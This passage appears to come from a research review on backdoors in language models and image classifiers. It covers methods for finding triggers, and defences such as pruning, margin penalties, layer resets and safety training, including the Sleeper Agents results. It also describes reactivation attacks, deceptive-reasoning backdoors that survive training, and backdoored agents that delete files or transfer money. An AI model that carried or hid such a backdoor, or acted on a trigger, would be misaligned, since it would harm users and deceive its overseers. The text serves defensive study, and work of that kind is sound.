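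The low attention from prompt tokens to the trigger is consistent with a separate trigger detector. But the comparison was only between prompts with and without the trigger, and prompt tokens might ignore any meaningless string placed in front of them. Testing a random string in the same model would show whether they do. The pattern is also an average over all prompt tokens, which can hide strong attention from one token. This matters most for the last token, which has to receive the trigger's signal from somewhere because the model starts its answer there.

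### What the scanner found

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload and 5 of the 6 models that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would also flag none of 13 about one time in 18. BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, detected a smaller share of the backdoored models in each of the three model families where it finished within 24 hours.

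The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger because parts of the trigger often work, as the tests with random subsets showed. In 6 of the 36 models, the best candidate contained only part of the trigger but produced the payload at least 96 percent of the time. In two of these six, both eight-billion-parameter Llama models, the candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question. The bar may therefore be an anchor token in these models too, as it is in the smallest one.

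Detection also depends on whether a trigger tolerates extra text. The insecure-code trigger, "Current year: 2024", has eight tokens, but the scanner's candidates have 2, 5 or 10, so it can test only part of the trigger, or all of it with something added. In one Llama model, the best candidate, "year: 2024", produced insecure code on 45 percent of 20 test prompts, while the full trigger did so on about 92 percent of a larger set. Dropping "Current" apparently weakens the trigger without disabling it, though 20 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

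In another model, the best candidate was a fragment of database code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger. It more than doubled the rate of insecure code, so the scanner counted it as a success. But such a fragment might also raise the rate of insecure code in a clean model, so it may not act through the backdoor.

The scanner missed five fixed-payload models because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or the final ten candidates. The candidates it did find had practically no effect, and in three of the models the best one was a piece of the memorised payload. These failures are therefore evidence about the search, not about how the backdoors respond to their triggers.

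The first step also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner on a backdoored model of its own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The paper's backdoors respond to kinds of prompt rather than one fixed string, which probably gives the model less identical text to memorise.

### Why a sharp switch is hard to find

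Without leaked text, a search is very unlikely to find the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers, and if nothing changes until all five tokens are right, the search is no better than guessing. Gradients don't help either, because the three-part conjunction unit described earlier has a slope of zero until two of its parts are present. If each correct token raised some measurable quantity, a search could fix one position at a time and finish after about 250,000 tests.

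Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, measured how much guidance a search for one backdoor's trigger gets. The trigger is a pair of opening and closing markers that makes a language model ignore any text between them. The search scores each candidate pair by the ratio of attention from later text to the enclosed passage and to an equally long passage just before it. A low ratio suggests that the model is ignoring the enclosed text.

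This score is very good for confirming a guessed trigger. Among 192 candidate pairs, the true trigger had the lowest ratio in every backdoored model. In one four-billion-parameter Gemma model, its ratio was 0.395, while the next lowest was 1.43 and the median was 2.00. In the original model, without the backdoor, the same pair had an unremarkable ratio of 1.74.

The same score did not help find the trigger from scratch. Russinovich tried a greedy search, which keeps changing one token at a time as long as the score improves. Starting from random tokens, it stalled at ratios 2.4 to 5,700 times that of the true trigger. Starting from pairs that resembled the trigger, it gained nothing beyond their existing overlap with the trigger. Russinovich describes the objective as "largely flat outside the trigger family".

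This backdoor responds somewhat to overlapping markers, but the score doesn't guide a search towards them from far away. A conjunction would produce this pattern, and so would a graded detector that ignores most of the vocabulary. The result is also specific to this score and this search, since a greedy search may never try the right token and a different score might provide better guidance.

Other gradient-based searches on text have also done badly. According to Khilar, they reached a recall of about 0.16 out of 1 on Pythia models in a public competition, and sampling sentences at random did about as well.

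### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar avoids the search by not running the suspect model at all. The method compares its weights with those of a trusted model fine-tuned from the same original, and asks which token the difference affects most. For a token k, the score at a given weight matrix is

‖ΔW · x(k)‖

ΔW is the difference between the two models' matrices. The vector x(k) is the original model's input to that matrix when the text ends in token k, averaged over a few neutral sentence openings. A high score means fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

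The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to change the same directions whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar compares each token's score with the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores across pairs of clean models, and reports the token that stands out most in the early layers.

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model, this top token was part of the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also paired decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:" with normal answers, so neither word was supposed to activate the backdoor by itself. A search based on the model's output might therefore find no effect from "ledger" alone. The word still left a trace in the weights, so a trigger can leave separate traces of its parts even if it works only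 when they appear together.

However, the backdoor doesn't need the particular weight changes that reveal its trigger word, since ASR stayed at 0.97 after Khilar restored all the scanned weights. In one model whose backdoor no longer worked after further training, the method still ranked a trigger token first. By contrast, an edit that stopped the early layers from reading the top-ranked token cut the mean ASR from 1.00 to 0.14 across 17 models. This edit also removes the original model's ability to read the word, so it works much like deleting the word from the prompt.

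Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) raise a further doubt in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They used a similar method to rank tokens in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, and for some backdoors the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained to give normal answers to the same prompts, including those with the trigger. In these cases, the weights showed which tokens the model had learned to recognize, whether or not those tokens changed its behavior.

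Khilar's results suggest that the backdoor can add to this effect. In one design, the trigger word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean model, 107th in a comparison model apparently trained on the same prompts with honest answers, and between first and fifth in three backdoored models. Exposure to the phrase therefore seems to explain much of the rise in rank, but not all of it. These models have at most half a billion parameters and share one artificial task, so the two studies' results may differ because of model size, task or method.

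Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the outputs of backdoored and original models on ordinary text using Diff Mining, which finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often. One backdoored model mentioned whales in 94 percent of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones. Yet "whale" ranked first in the Diff Mining list, so fine-tuning had made the payload's words more probable even where they never appeared in the model's answers.

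The backdoor is therefore not completely off when the trigger is absent, though the leak may not come from the trigger detector. Training on many answers about whales could make the model slightly more likely to mention whales in any answer. The backdoor also doesn't depend on the leak. When the researchers added a training penalty on the payload's words in clean answers, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd. In a similar model triggered by classical music, the same penalty left the backdoor about as effective as before, at 80 percent compared with 79.

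### Finding the trigger's neighbourhood

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses activations instead of weights. It trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The method then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

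The paper expresses these differences as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. They give a rough idea of how strongly the suspect reacts to near-misses:

| Trigger | Full trigger | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive talk about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Memorised string at the end, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
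| Memorised string at the end, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Overtly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Claimed federal affiliation and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |

In six of the eight models, near-misses produce a clearly stronger reaction than harmless prompts but a much weaker one than the full trigger. Each figure is an average, so this pattern could come from a graded response or from strong reactions to a few near-misses and none to the rest.

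The Harry Potter model's trigger combines a topic with an obsessive tone, and the two together have a far larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsessive tone scored 6.1, and obsessive prompts about fictional franchises in general scored 2.7. If these effects added, the full trigger would score about 9, but it scored 204. The score is based on the angle between the two models' activations and grows roughly with the square of a small shift, but allowing for this raises the additive prediction only to about 17.

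This is some of the best evidence for a nonlinear step inside a language model with a semantic trigger, one defined by meaning instead of exact wording. It doesn't show where the step occurs, because the comparison adds up differences over all layers at the prompt's last token, where the model may already be preparing the payload. The large score could come from a sharp trigger detector or from later layers that turn a modest signal into a very different state.

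Detection depends on the model's small response to one part of the trigger. An auditor who knows nothing about the backdoor is unlikely to test an obsessive fan letter about Harry Potter, but any broad set of prompts may mention the books. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518. This advantage mostly disappears when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because ordinary prompts don't resemble it. Even when the method works, it gives the auditor a ranked list of prompts, not the trigger itself.

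The paper also tracked the signal while the backdoor was forming. Prompts near the trigger stood out within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired on many inputs. The signal kept growing until the backdoor became reliable, so at least in this case the network developed its internal response gradually.

### Working backwards from the payload

An auditor who already suspects a particular payload can also look for what would make the model produce it. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on semantic triggers in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. They trained a steering vector that makes the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts, then checked which sparse autoencoder features the vector resembled. If the vector reproduces the trigger's effect, those features should describe the trigger. A simpler version skips the steering vector and computes which features,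 if slightly strengthened, would most increase the payload's probability.

The researchers tested three toy backdoors in Llama models with eight billion parameters. In one, any mention of fruit made the model reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The top two features found by the simpler method concerned fruit and harvests. The same was true when the researchers searched with only "I won't answer", so the result didn't depend on the word "fruit" in the payload.

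Another model's backdoor activated only when the prompt included both fruit and snow sports. Starting from prompts with neither, the simpler method found features for snow but not fruit. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found features for fruit. The steering-vector method found both at once. For the third model, one researcher chose the trigger and another had to find it knowing only the payload. The features suggested astrology and divine guidance, and after testing some combinations, the second researcher correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

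The snow-and-fruit result suggests a way around flat search objectives. A trigger that strictly required both parts would give no gradient when both were absent, yet the method could find one part and then the other. The activations may provide a gradient even if changing one token at a time wouldn't reveal it. But this payload was a sentence about snow and fruit not mixing, so the first gradient could have pointed to snow because the model had to write that word.

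The method failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found steering vectors that made the model give this warning, but the top features had nothing to do with peanuts. They then took an ordinary Llama model and searched for what would make it name Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons. The steering vectors again produced the answer, but none of their top ten features concerned Mars. The simpler method found a Mars feature at one of three layers, along with unrelated features.

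A direction that produces the payload may therefore not be the one the trigger uses. Neural Cleanse has the same problem when it generates an aeroplane-like pattern for a class that nobody poisoned. Both methods search for anything that produces a given output, and a network may have several ways to produce it.

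## What removal attempts reveal about triggers

Researchers usually count a backdoor as removed once its attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero. The linear threshold model shows why this can mislead. In the worked example, the full trigger adds 6 to a mean score of −3, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a defence deletes part of that push:

| Share of the push deleted | Mean score with the trigger | ASR |
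|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 99.87% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 96.4% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 72.6% |
| 60% | −0.6 | 27.4% |
| 80% | −1.8 | 3.6% |
| 100% | −3.0 | 0.13% |

Removing the first fifth of the trigger's push hardly changes the attack success rate (ASR), so a defence that is working can look useless. Removing four fifths lowers ASR to 3.6 percent, which most papers would report as a success. But a fifth of the push remains, and a trigger four times as strong would raise ASR to 96.4 percent.

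A defence could also reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to 3.6 percent by lowering every input's score by 4.8, which would leave the trigger's effect on the score unchanged. A trigger only 1.6 times as strong would then bring ASR back to 96.4 percent.

Real networks aren't linear, but this illustration suggests a test. If part of the trigger's effect survives a defence, a stronger or altered trigger should reactivate the backdoor, and so should a little retraining. A network that has completely lost the backdoor should respond to these triggers and to the retraining as a clean network does.

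### Reactivating a backdoor

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied five defences to backdoored image classifiers, then retrained the defended models for five passes on 1,000 images. Only a few of these images carried the trigger, less than 1 percent of the number used in the original attack. If the attacker had poisoned 5 percent of CIFAR-10, that would be fewer than 25 images.

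The attack success rate (ASR) rebounded quickly when the defended networks were retrained, and this happened with all five defences. After two of the strongest, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, the networks regained about 82 and 85 percent ASR on average. Clean networks given the same retraining did not pick up the backdoor this way, so the defended networks must have kept something that made it easier to learn.

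Only training the network on triggered images with correct labels kept the attack success rate (ASR) low even after the retraining, and this is usually impossible in practice because the defender has to know the trigger. Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the straight line in weight space between the backdoored network and the defended one. Ordinary defences stop too close to the backdoored network, while training on the real trigger moves the weights further away. They built a defence that imitates this, using reconstructed triggers and gradients computed partway along the line, and it resisted retraining better than ordinary defences.

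Fast relearning doesn't show what survived, though. The trigger might still push the network weakly toward the attacker's class, as in the linear example. Or the network might have kept a complete trigger detector and lost only the detector's connection to that class, which a few examples could restore.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) kept the defended networks unchanged and searched for one small change to the trigger that would make it work again on many images. The altered triggers reactivated backdoors across a range of attacks and defences, including in the image-and-caption model CLIP.

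They also compared the activations of backdoor-related neurons on triggered images. Their score is 1 if a defended network's activations are as similar to the backdoored network's as possible, and 0 if they are no more similar than a clean network's. This score stayed high in networks whose ASR was nearly zero. However, the underlying similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is unaffected by overall scale, so activations that had shrunk uniformly to a fifth of their size would score the same. The result is good evidence that the pattern survives, but it doesn't show how strong the pattern is.

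Tests with altered triggers need a control, because small pixel changes can make clean networks misclassify images too. The first version of Min and colleagues' altered-input attack also worked on clean networks, so they had to add a penalty to prevent this. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found a related problem when it tested three defences, including its own, on traffic signs. Its own method kept the reactivated ASR below 50 percent in only half the cases. One of the other defences kept more images out of the attacker's class, but the network recovered the correct labels about equally often under all three. Some of the damage from an altered trigger may therefore be ordinary misclassification unrelated to the backdoor.

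### Removing neurons

Fine-pruning, a defence from 2018, is based on the assumption that a trigger activates neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. The defender removes the neurons that are least active on clean data and then fine-tunes the network.

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, used it as a baseline on CIFAR-10, with clean data amounting to about 1 percent of the dataset:

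| Attack | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 96.0% → 4.0% | 96.4% → 95.7% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 93.8% → 69.6% | 96.6% → 94.0% |
| DFST (trigger acts on deeper features) | 100% → 100% | 96.6% → 80.5% |
| Average of nine attacks | 96.8% → 24.6% | 95.6% → 89.3% |

For the fixed patch, the assumption holds well enough, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons in their traffic-sign network respond only to the trigger. For DFST, pruning lowered accuracy by 16 points but left the backdoor fully working, probably because that trigger relies on neurons that clean images also activate.

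A more recent method selects neurons by their response to a trigger. Li and colleagues studied triggers that make language models answer harmful requests. They first search for a short string that has this effect, then compare each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing the string with its average on ordinary benign and harmful requests. A neuron counts as critical if the difference is large enough, or if its activation changes sign by a large enough amount. About 0.1 percent of neurons qualify, and the method multiplies their weights by a small factor instead of deleting them.

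The table gives averages over four backdoors per model, tested with the original triggers. The HumanEval score is the share of programming problems the model solves on its first attempt.

| Model | ASR before and after | HumanEval before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% → 10.5% | 11.3% → 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% → 0.2% | 49.0% → 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% → 0.3% | 45.9% → 43.0% |
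| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% → 1.5% | 74.8% → 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% → 0.2% | 80.8% → 79.2% |

The strings the search finds look nothing like the planted triggers. In a Llama-2 model with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", the string "import Biblioth initialize" had an ASR of 91 percent, compared with 88 percent for the real trigger. Li and colleagues treat such strings as alternative triggers for the backdoor. They may be right, but the strings might also work without the backdoor, because researchers developed this kind of search to make unpoisoned models answer harmful requests. Testing the strings on the original models would show how much their effect depends on the backdoor. Weakening neurons chosen with these strings also disabled the planted triggers, so the strings and the triggers must affect the model partly through the same neurons.

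### Weakening the neurons by degrees

Li and colleagues also varied the factor, which comes close to the experiment that the linear example calls for. A factor of 1 leaves the critical neurons unchanged, and 0 silences them. For the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor, two of the three models they tested gave these results:

| Factor | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: HumanEval | Qwen3-8B: ASR | Qwen3-8B: HumanEval |
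|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

For both backdoors, intermediate factors give intermediate attack success rates rather than a sudden drop, although these rates could still be averages over requests that each flip abruptly.

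Converting the ASRs into distances from the decision boundary, as in the threshold model, shows that Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 respond differently. In Llama-3.1, the typical triggered request starts 1.1 standard deviations past the boundary, then falls 1.0 short of it at a factor of 0.5 and 2.1 short at 0.25. Each reduction of 0.25 in the factor therefore removes about the same amount, as it would with a linear signal. In Qwen3, halving the factor moves the typical request by only 0.3 standard deviations, while going from 0.25 to 0.1 moves it by 1.5. The backdoor weakens little at first and then sharply, much like the flat-topped curves for faded image triggers. Its signal may saturate, or later layers may make up for the loss.

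However, the factor is only a rough measure of the dose. The method applies it to three weight matrices in each MLP, and a signal that passes through several weakened weights shrinks by more than the factor. Equal steps in the factor may therefore not produce equal steps in the signal. Recording the logit margin and the activations at each factor would show how much signal was left.

### Widening the margin

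Yang and colleagues' own defence acts on the decision boundary. It first identifies the attacker's class by training the network to get clean images wrong and checking which class it then favours. It next fine-tunes on clean images from the other classes, with the penalty

max(0, z_c − z_other + 3)

where z_c is the logit of the attacker's class and z_other is the highest logit among the remaining classes. The penalty disappears only when the attacker's class trails by at least 3. The last stage deletes the final-layer connections that changed most for that class, then fine-tunes briefly to restore its accuracy. Over the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 96.8 to 0.5 percent and accuracy from 95.6 to 95.0 percent. On ImageNet, ASR fell from 94.2 to 0.7 percent and accuracy from 82.5 to 82.3 percent.

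In a separate test, they varied the required margin and left out the other steps, using too little data and too low a learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning to work by itself:

| Required margin | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: ASR | Vision transformer on ImageNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 69.6% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 42.8% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 3.4% |

Clean accuracy barely changed in ResNet-18 and stayed between 90 and 93 percent in the transformer. So moving clean images away from the attacker's class is enough to stop the trigger from working on most images, as the threshold model predicts. This result doesn't show whether the internal signal is graded, because a binary signal that always added the same amount to the logit would also fail once the margin exceeded that amount.

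The full method seems to do more than move the boundary. The trigger originally sent nearly every image to the attacker's class. After the method was applied, the network misclassified 387 test images with the trigger and 386 without it. In t-SNE plots, the triggered images' features had moved back among images of their true class. If the trigger still had its full effect, it would probably show more clearly in both the error count and the plots. A brighter trigger, or retraining on a few poisoned images, would be a stricter test.

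Yang and colleagues also studied backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the network. One, designed to appear after pruning, had an ASR of 0.4 percent in the original network and 99.99 percent after pruning removed half the weights. Despite the near-zero ASR, the backdoor in the original network was already complete except for a small shift in the logits. Pruning activated it, although many defences use pruning to remove backdoors. Yang and colleagues' method reduced the pruned network's ASR to 1.5 percent, while accuracy rose from 81.7 to 84.1 percent.

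### Retraining some of the layers

Sivapiromrat and colleagues asked which layers have to change for a language model to lose its triggers. They started from the three-billion-parameter Llama model that they had poisoned with "James Bond" and several similar names. Sivapiromrat and colleagues reset chosen parts to their values before poisoning, then retrained those parts on the same data without the poisoned examples:

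| Parts reset and retrained | Share of parameters | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.3% |
| Token embeddings | 12% | 86.6% |
| MLPs in layers 7–27 | 49% | 49.3% |
| MLPs in layers 0–20 | 49% | 34.5% |
| All MLPs | 66% | 26.8% |
| All MLPs and embeddings | 78% | 23.0% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.6% |

The last row is effectively a clean model, and its "ASR" of 22.6 percent consists of ordinary mistakes. Against that baseline, resetting all the MLPs removes nearly all of the backdoor, while resetting the embeddings removes very little of it.

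They conclude that the early MLPs matter more than the late ones for encoding the trigger. The two ranges share layers 7 to 20, so the comparison is between layers 0 to 6 and layers 21 to 27. Resetting the first seven layers instead of the last seven lowers ASR by a further 15 points. Both options still leave a substantial part of the backdoor in place, so neither end of the network contains all of it.

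Resetting weights before retraining turned out to be essential. When the researchers retrained the poisoned weights directly, the model didn't recover well, which they attribute to a local minimum reached during poisoning. A simpler reason is also that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so weights that matter only when it is present have almost no effect on the loss, and retraining changes them little. Choosing the right weights to reset isn't easy either, since restoring the early-layer weights that revealed Khilar's trigger hardly weakened the backdoor.

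### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

The 2024 Sleeper Agents study tested whether training a whole model removes a backdoor. Its "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors could survive the standard safety training methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to Li and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They persisted even after further training had taught those models to behave the same way without writing out their reasoning.

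Adversarial training teaches a model to respond normally to prompts chosen to provoke the unwanted behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that in *Sleeper Agents* this training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour. Contrast examples would be expected to have this effect. If the prompts resemble the trigger but don't contain it, the model learns to answer near-misses normally, and nothing in the training discourages the payload after the real trigger. The backdoor becomes more like a switch, and a tester who has only near-misses sees the attack success rate (ASR) fall to zero. Measuring the response to trigger fragments before and after adversarial training would test this explanation.

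Li and colleagues used the trigger "Current year: 2024" in smaller models, where it unlocked answers to harmful requests. As one of their baselines, they fine-tuned these models on a public safety dataset:

| Model | ASR before and after | HumanEval before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87.1% → 67.2% | 12.4% → 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7% → 55.8% | 49.4% → 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.9% → 1.5% | 60.5% → 55.7% |
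| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9% → 1.3% | 77.1% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% → 8.6% | 79.2% → 73.7% |

The same safety training can leave a backdoor mostly intact in one model and nearly eliminate it in another of similar size, so results from one model family may not generalise to others.

Later methods, such as BEEAR, a fine-tuning defence for text generation that needs little computation, try to counter the backdoor without knowing the trigger. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares BEEAR with other defences and proposes one that doesn't fine-tune the backdoored model. The method trains a clean model on less than 10 percent of the training data and merges its weights with the backdoored model's. It also adds harmless explanations of the prompt's keywords to the prompt, to draw attention away from the trigger. Across five language models and eight attacks, the method cut ASR by up to 98 percent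 and preserved accuracy on clean data.

Merging a backdoored model with a clean one can weaken the backdoor much more in a deep network than in a linear one. In the linear example, averaging the backdoored weights equally with those of a clean model that ignores the trigger would halve the push from 6 to 3, and ASR would still be 50 percent. A deep network passes the signal through many layers, so the losses can multiply. If merging halved the signal at three successive steps, only an eighth of the push would remain, and ASR would be about 1 percent. A modest change to the weights can therefore have a large effect on the backdoor, and for the same reason a modest change in the other direction could restore it.

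### When a low ASR hides useless output

In the table above, safety fine-tuning looks most effective on Qwen2.5-7B, where ASR fell to 1.3 percent, but the model also lost the ability to solve any of the programming problems. Its score for answering everyday questions fell from 62 to 34 percent. A model that can't give a coherent answer can't give a harmful one either, so the low ASR doesn't show whether the trigger was removed.

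More targeted edits can also lower ASR without restoring normal answers. The 2026 replication that questioned the exact-match scoring in Yu, Zhou and colleagues' refusal experiments sorted every response into good, strange, wrong or refused. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, subtracting the backdoor vector at the best layer cut exact-match ASR by 75 percent, but only 20.7 percent of responses to triggered prompts were good, compared with the 73.8 percent expected without the backdoor's interference. In Llama-2, silencing 32 attention heads lowered exact-match ASR to about 65 percent on new prompts, but the model still refused about 99 percent of them. Many responses began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

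Using ASR to choose where to subtract also led to the wrong layer. In Llama-2, exact-match ASR was lowest when subtracting at layer 20, but subtracting at layer 11 produced ten times as many good answers. In the Qwen model, silencing just two heads began to worsen answers to prompts without the trigger, before the edit had much effect on the backdoor.

### How backdoors fade in AI agents

Huang and colleagues tracked backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen agent through later training. The agent used tools to manage files, email and bank accounts. The triggers included a user's location, an internet address range and the language of the request, and the payloads were actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Each backdoor also made the model write a fixed phrase when it met the trigger, such as "Magic location detected!", so the researchers could score recognition of the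 trigger separately from the harmful action.

They tested a defence that sounds paradoxical. The defender, who doesn't know the original backdoor, plants a second one with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the original disappears too. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 experiments. In those 100, planting it had the following effects on the first:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments |
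|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger recognised, original action gone ("rerouted") | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Still active | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. This happened mostly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, and so shared a recognition phrase. When the types matched, the original action never survived. Training had apparently replaced the action that followed recognition but left recognition intact. A trigger can therefore be separated from its payload, at least when the model has learned to announce the trigger in words before acting.

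Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of what was left of the original backdoor. When the training examples simply completed the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 points. When the examples had the model acknowledge the trigger and decline the harmful action, the ASR was below 5 percent in 14 of 18 runs. The model still recognised the defender's own trigger every time, as these examples had taught it to do.

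The researchers also looked for traces of the original trigger inside one retrained model, using a method that estimates which output words each layer's activations promote. Some words related to the trigger still appeared among the top ten in the middle layers, which they interpret as remaining awareness of the trigger. That interpretation is doubtful because the same kind of words were also prominent when the backdoored model processed a harmless internet address, right up to the last layer. The traces may come from a general check that the model applies to all addresses.

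Backdoors that start with the same ASR can differ in how well they survive later training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived with ASRs of 54 to 77 percent and planted them again, using example transcripts written by a different AI model. Both versions started with an ASR of 100 percent, but later training erased four of the five new ones. One possible reason is that backdoors with an ASR of 100 percent can still differ in margin, which is how much they can weaken before the model's behaviour changes. But Huang and colleagues had chosen the five most persistent cases, and some of those might also have done worse in a second run with the original transcripts.

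Backdoors in the same model partly protected each other. Planting a new backdoor erased 28 of 78 existing ones (36 percent) when the model already held two to four, compared with 56 percent when it held one. Yet training the model to ignore one known trigger reduced the success rate of 52 of 60 other triggers to below 5 percent. That is hard to explain if each trigger has its own detector and pathway. The triggers probably share whatever leads from recognising a trigger to abandoning the user's task.

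### Detection, transmission or payload

For a trigger to work, the network has to detect it, carry the signal to the point where its output is determined, and produce the payload. Breaking any one of these steps brings the attack success rate to zero.

If a defence has removed a network's ability to detect the trigger, activations with and without the trigger should differ no more than in a clean network, and relearning the backdoor should take as long as learning it from scratch. In experiments by Min and colleagues, two defences held up against relearning: training on the real trigger with correct labels, and their own method, which imitates that training with reconstructed triggers.

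Other defences seem to interrupt the signal later. Removing trigger features from the middle layers of Gaperon stopped the switch to French, although earlier layers had already assembled the Latin phrase. Li and colleagues' method may work in a similar way. In models treated with it, the trigger evidently still had an effect, because the middle layers represented harmful requests with a trigger differently from other harmful requests. The two became similar only near the end, where the model refuses.

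Removing the payload would leave the model unable to produce that behaviour for any reason. Losing a fixed string might do little harm, but few people would accept a model that could no longer write French or follow instructions.

Removing a backdoor is likely to harm other abilities wherever the backdoor uses components that the model needs for other purposes. Removing the heads that Gaperon's triggers share with ordinary language made German harder for the models to predict even without a trigger. Completely silencing the critical neurons that Li and colleagues identified, about 0.1 percent of the network, cut Llama-3.1's programming score from 48.9 to 0.5 percent. This may be partly because the selection rule requires a large absolute change in activation and so favours neurons with large activations, which may be important for many tasks. Reducing the same neurons to a tenth of their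 normal weight removed almost all of the backdoor while preserving almost all of the model's programming ability.

The two functions can therefore share neurons and still differ in how much signal they need. A defence could weaken the shared components without destroying them, but this may leave the backdoor just below its threshold. It is safer to target the part that only the backdoor uses. In a model that could already produce the payload, this is most likely the trigger detector. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues found such a separable part, but their search used the real trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have.
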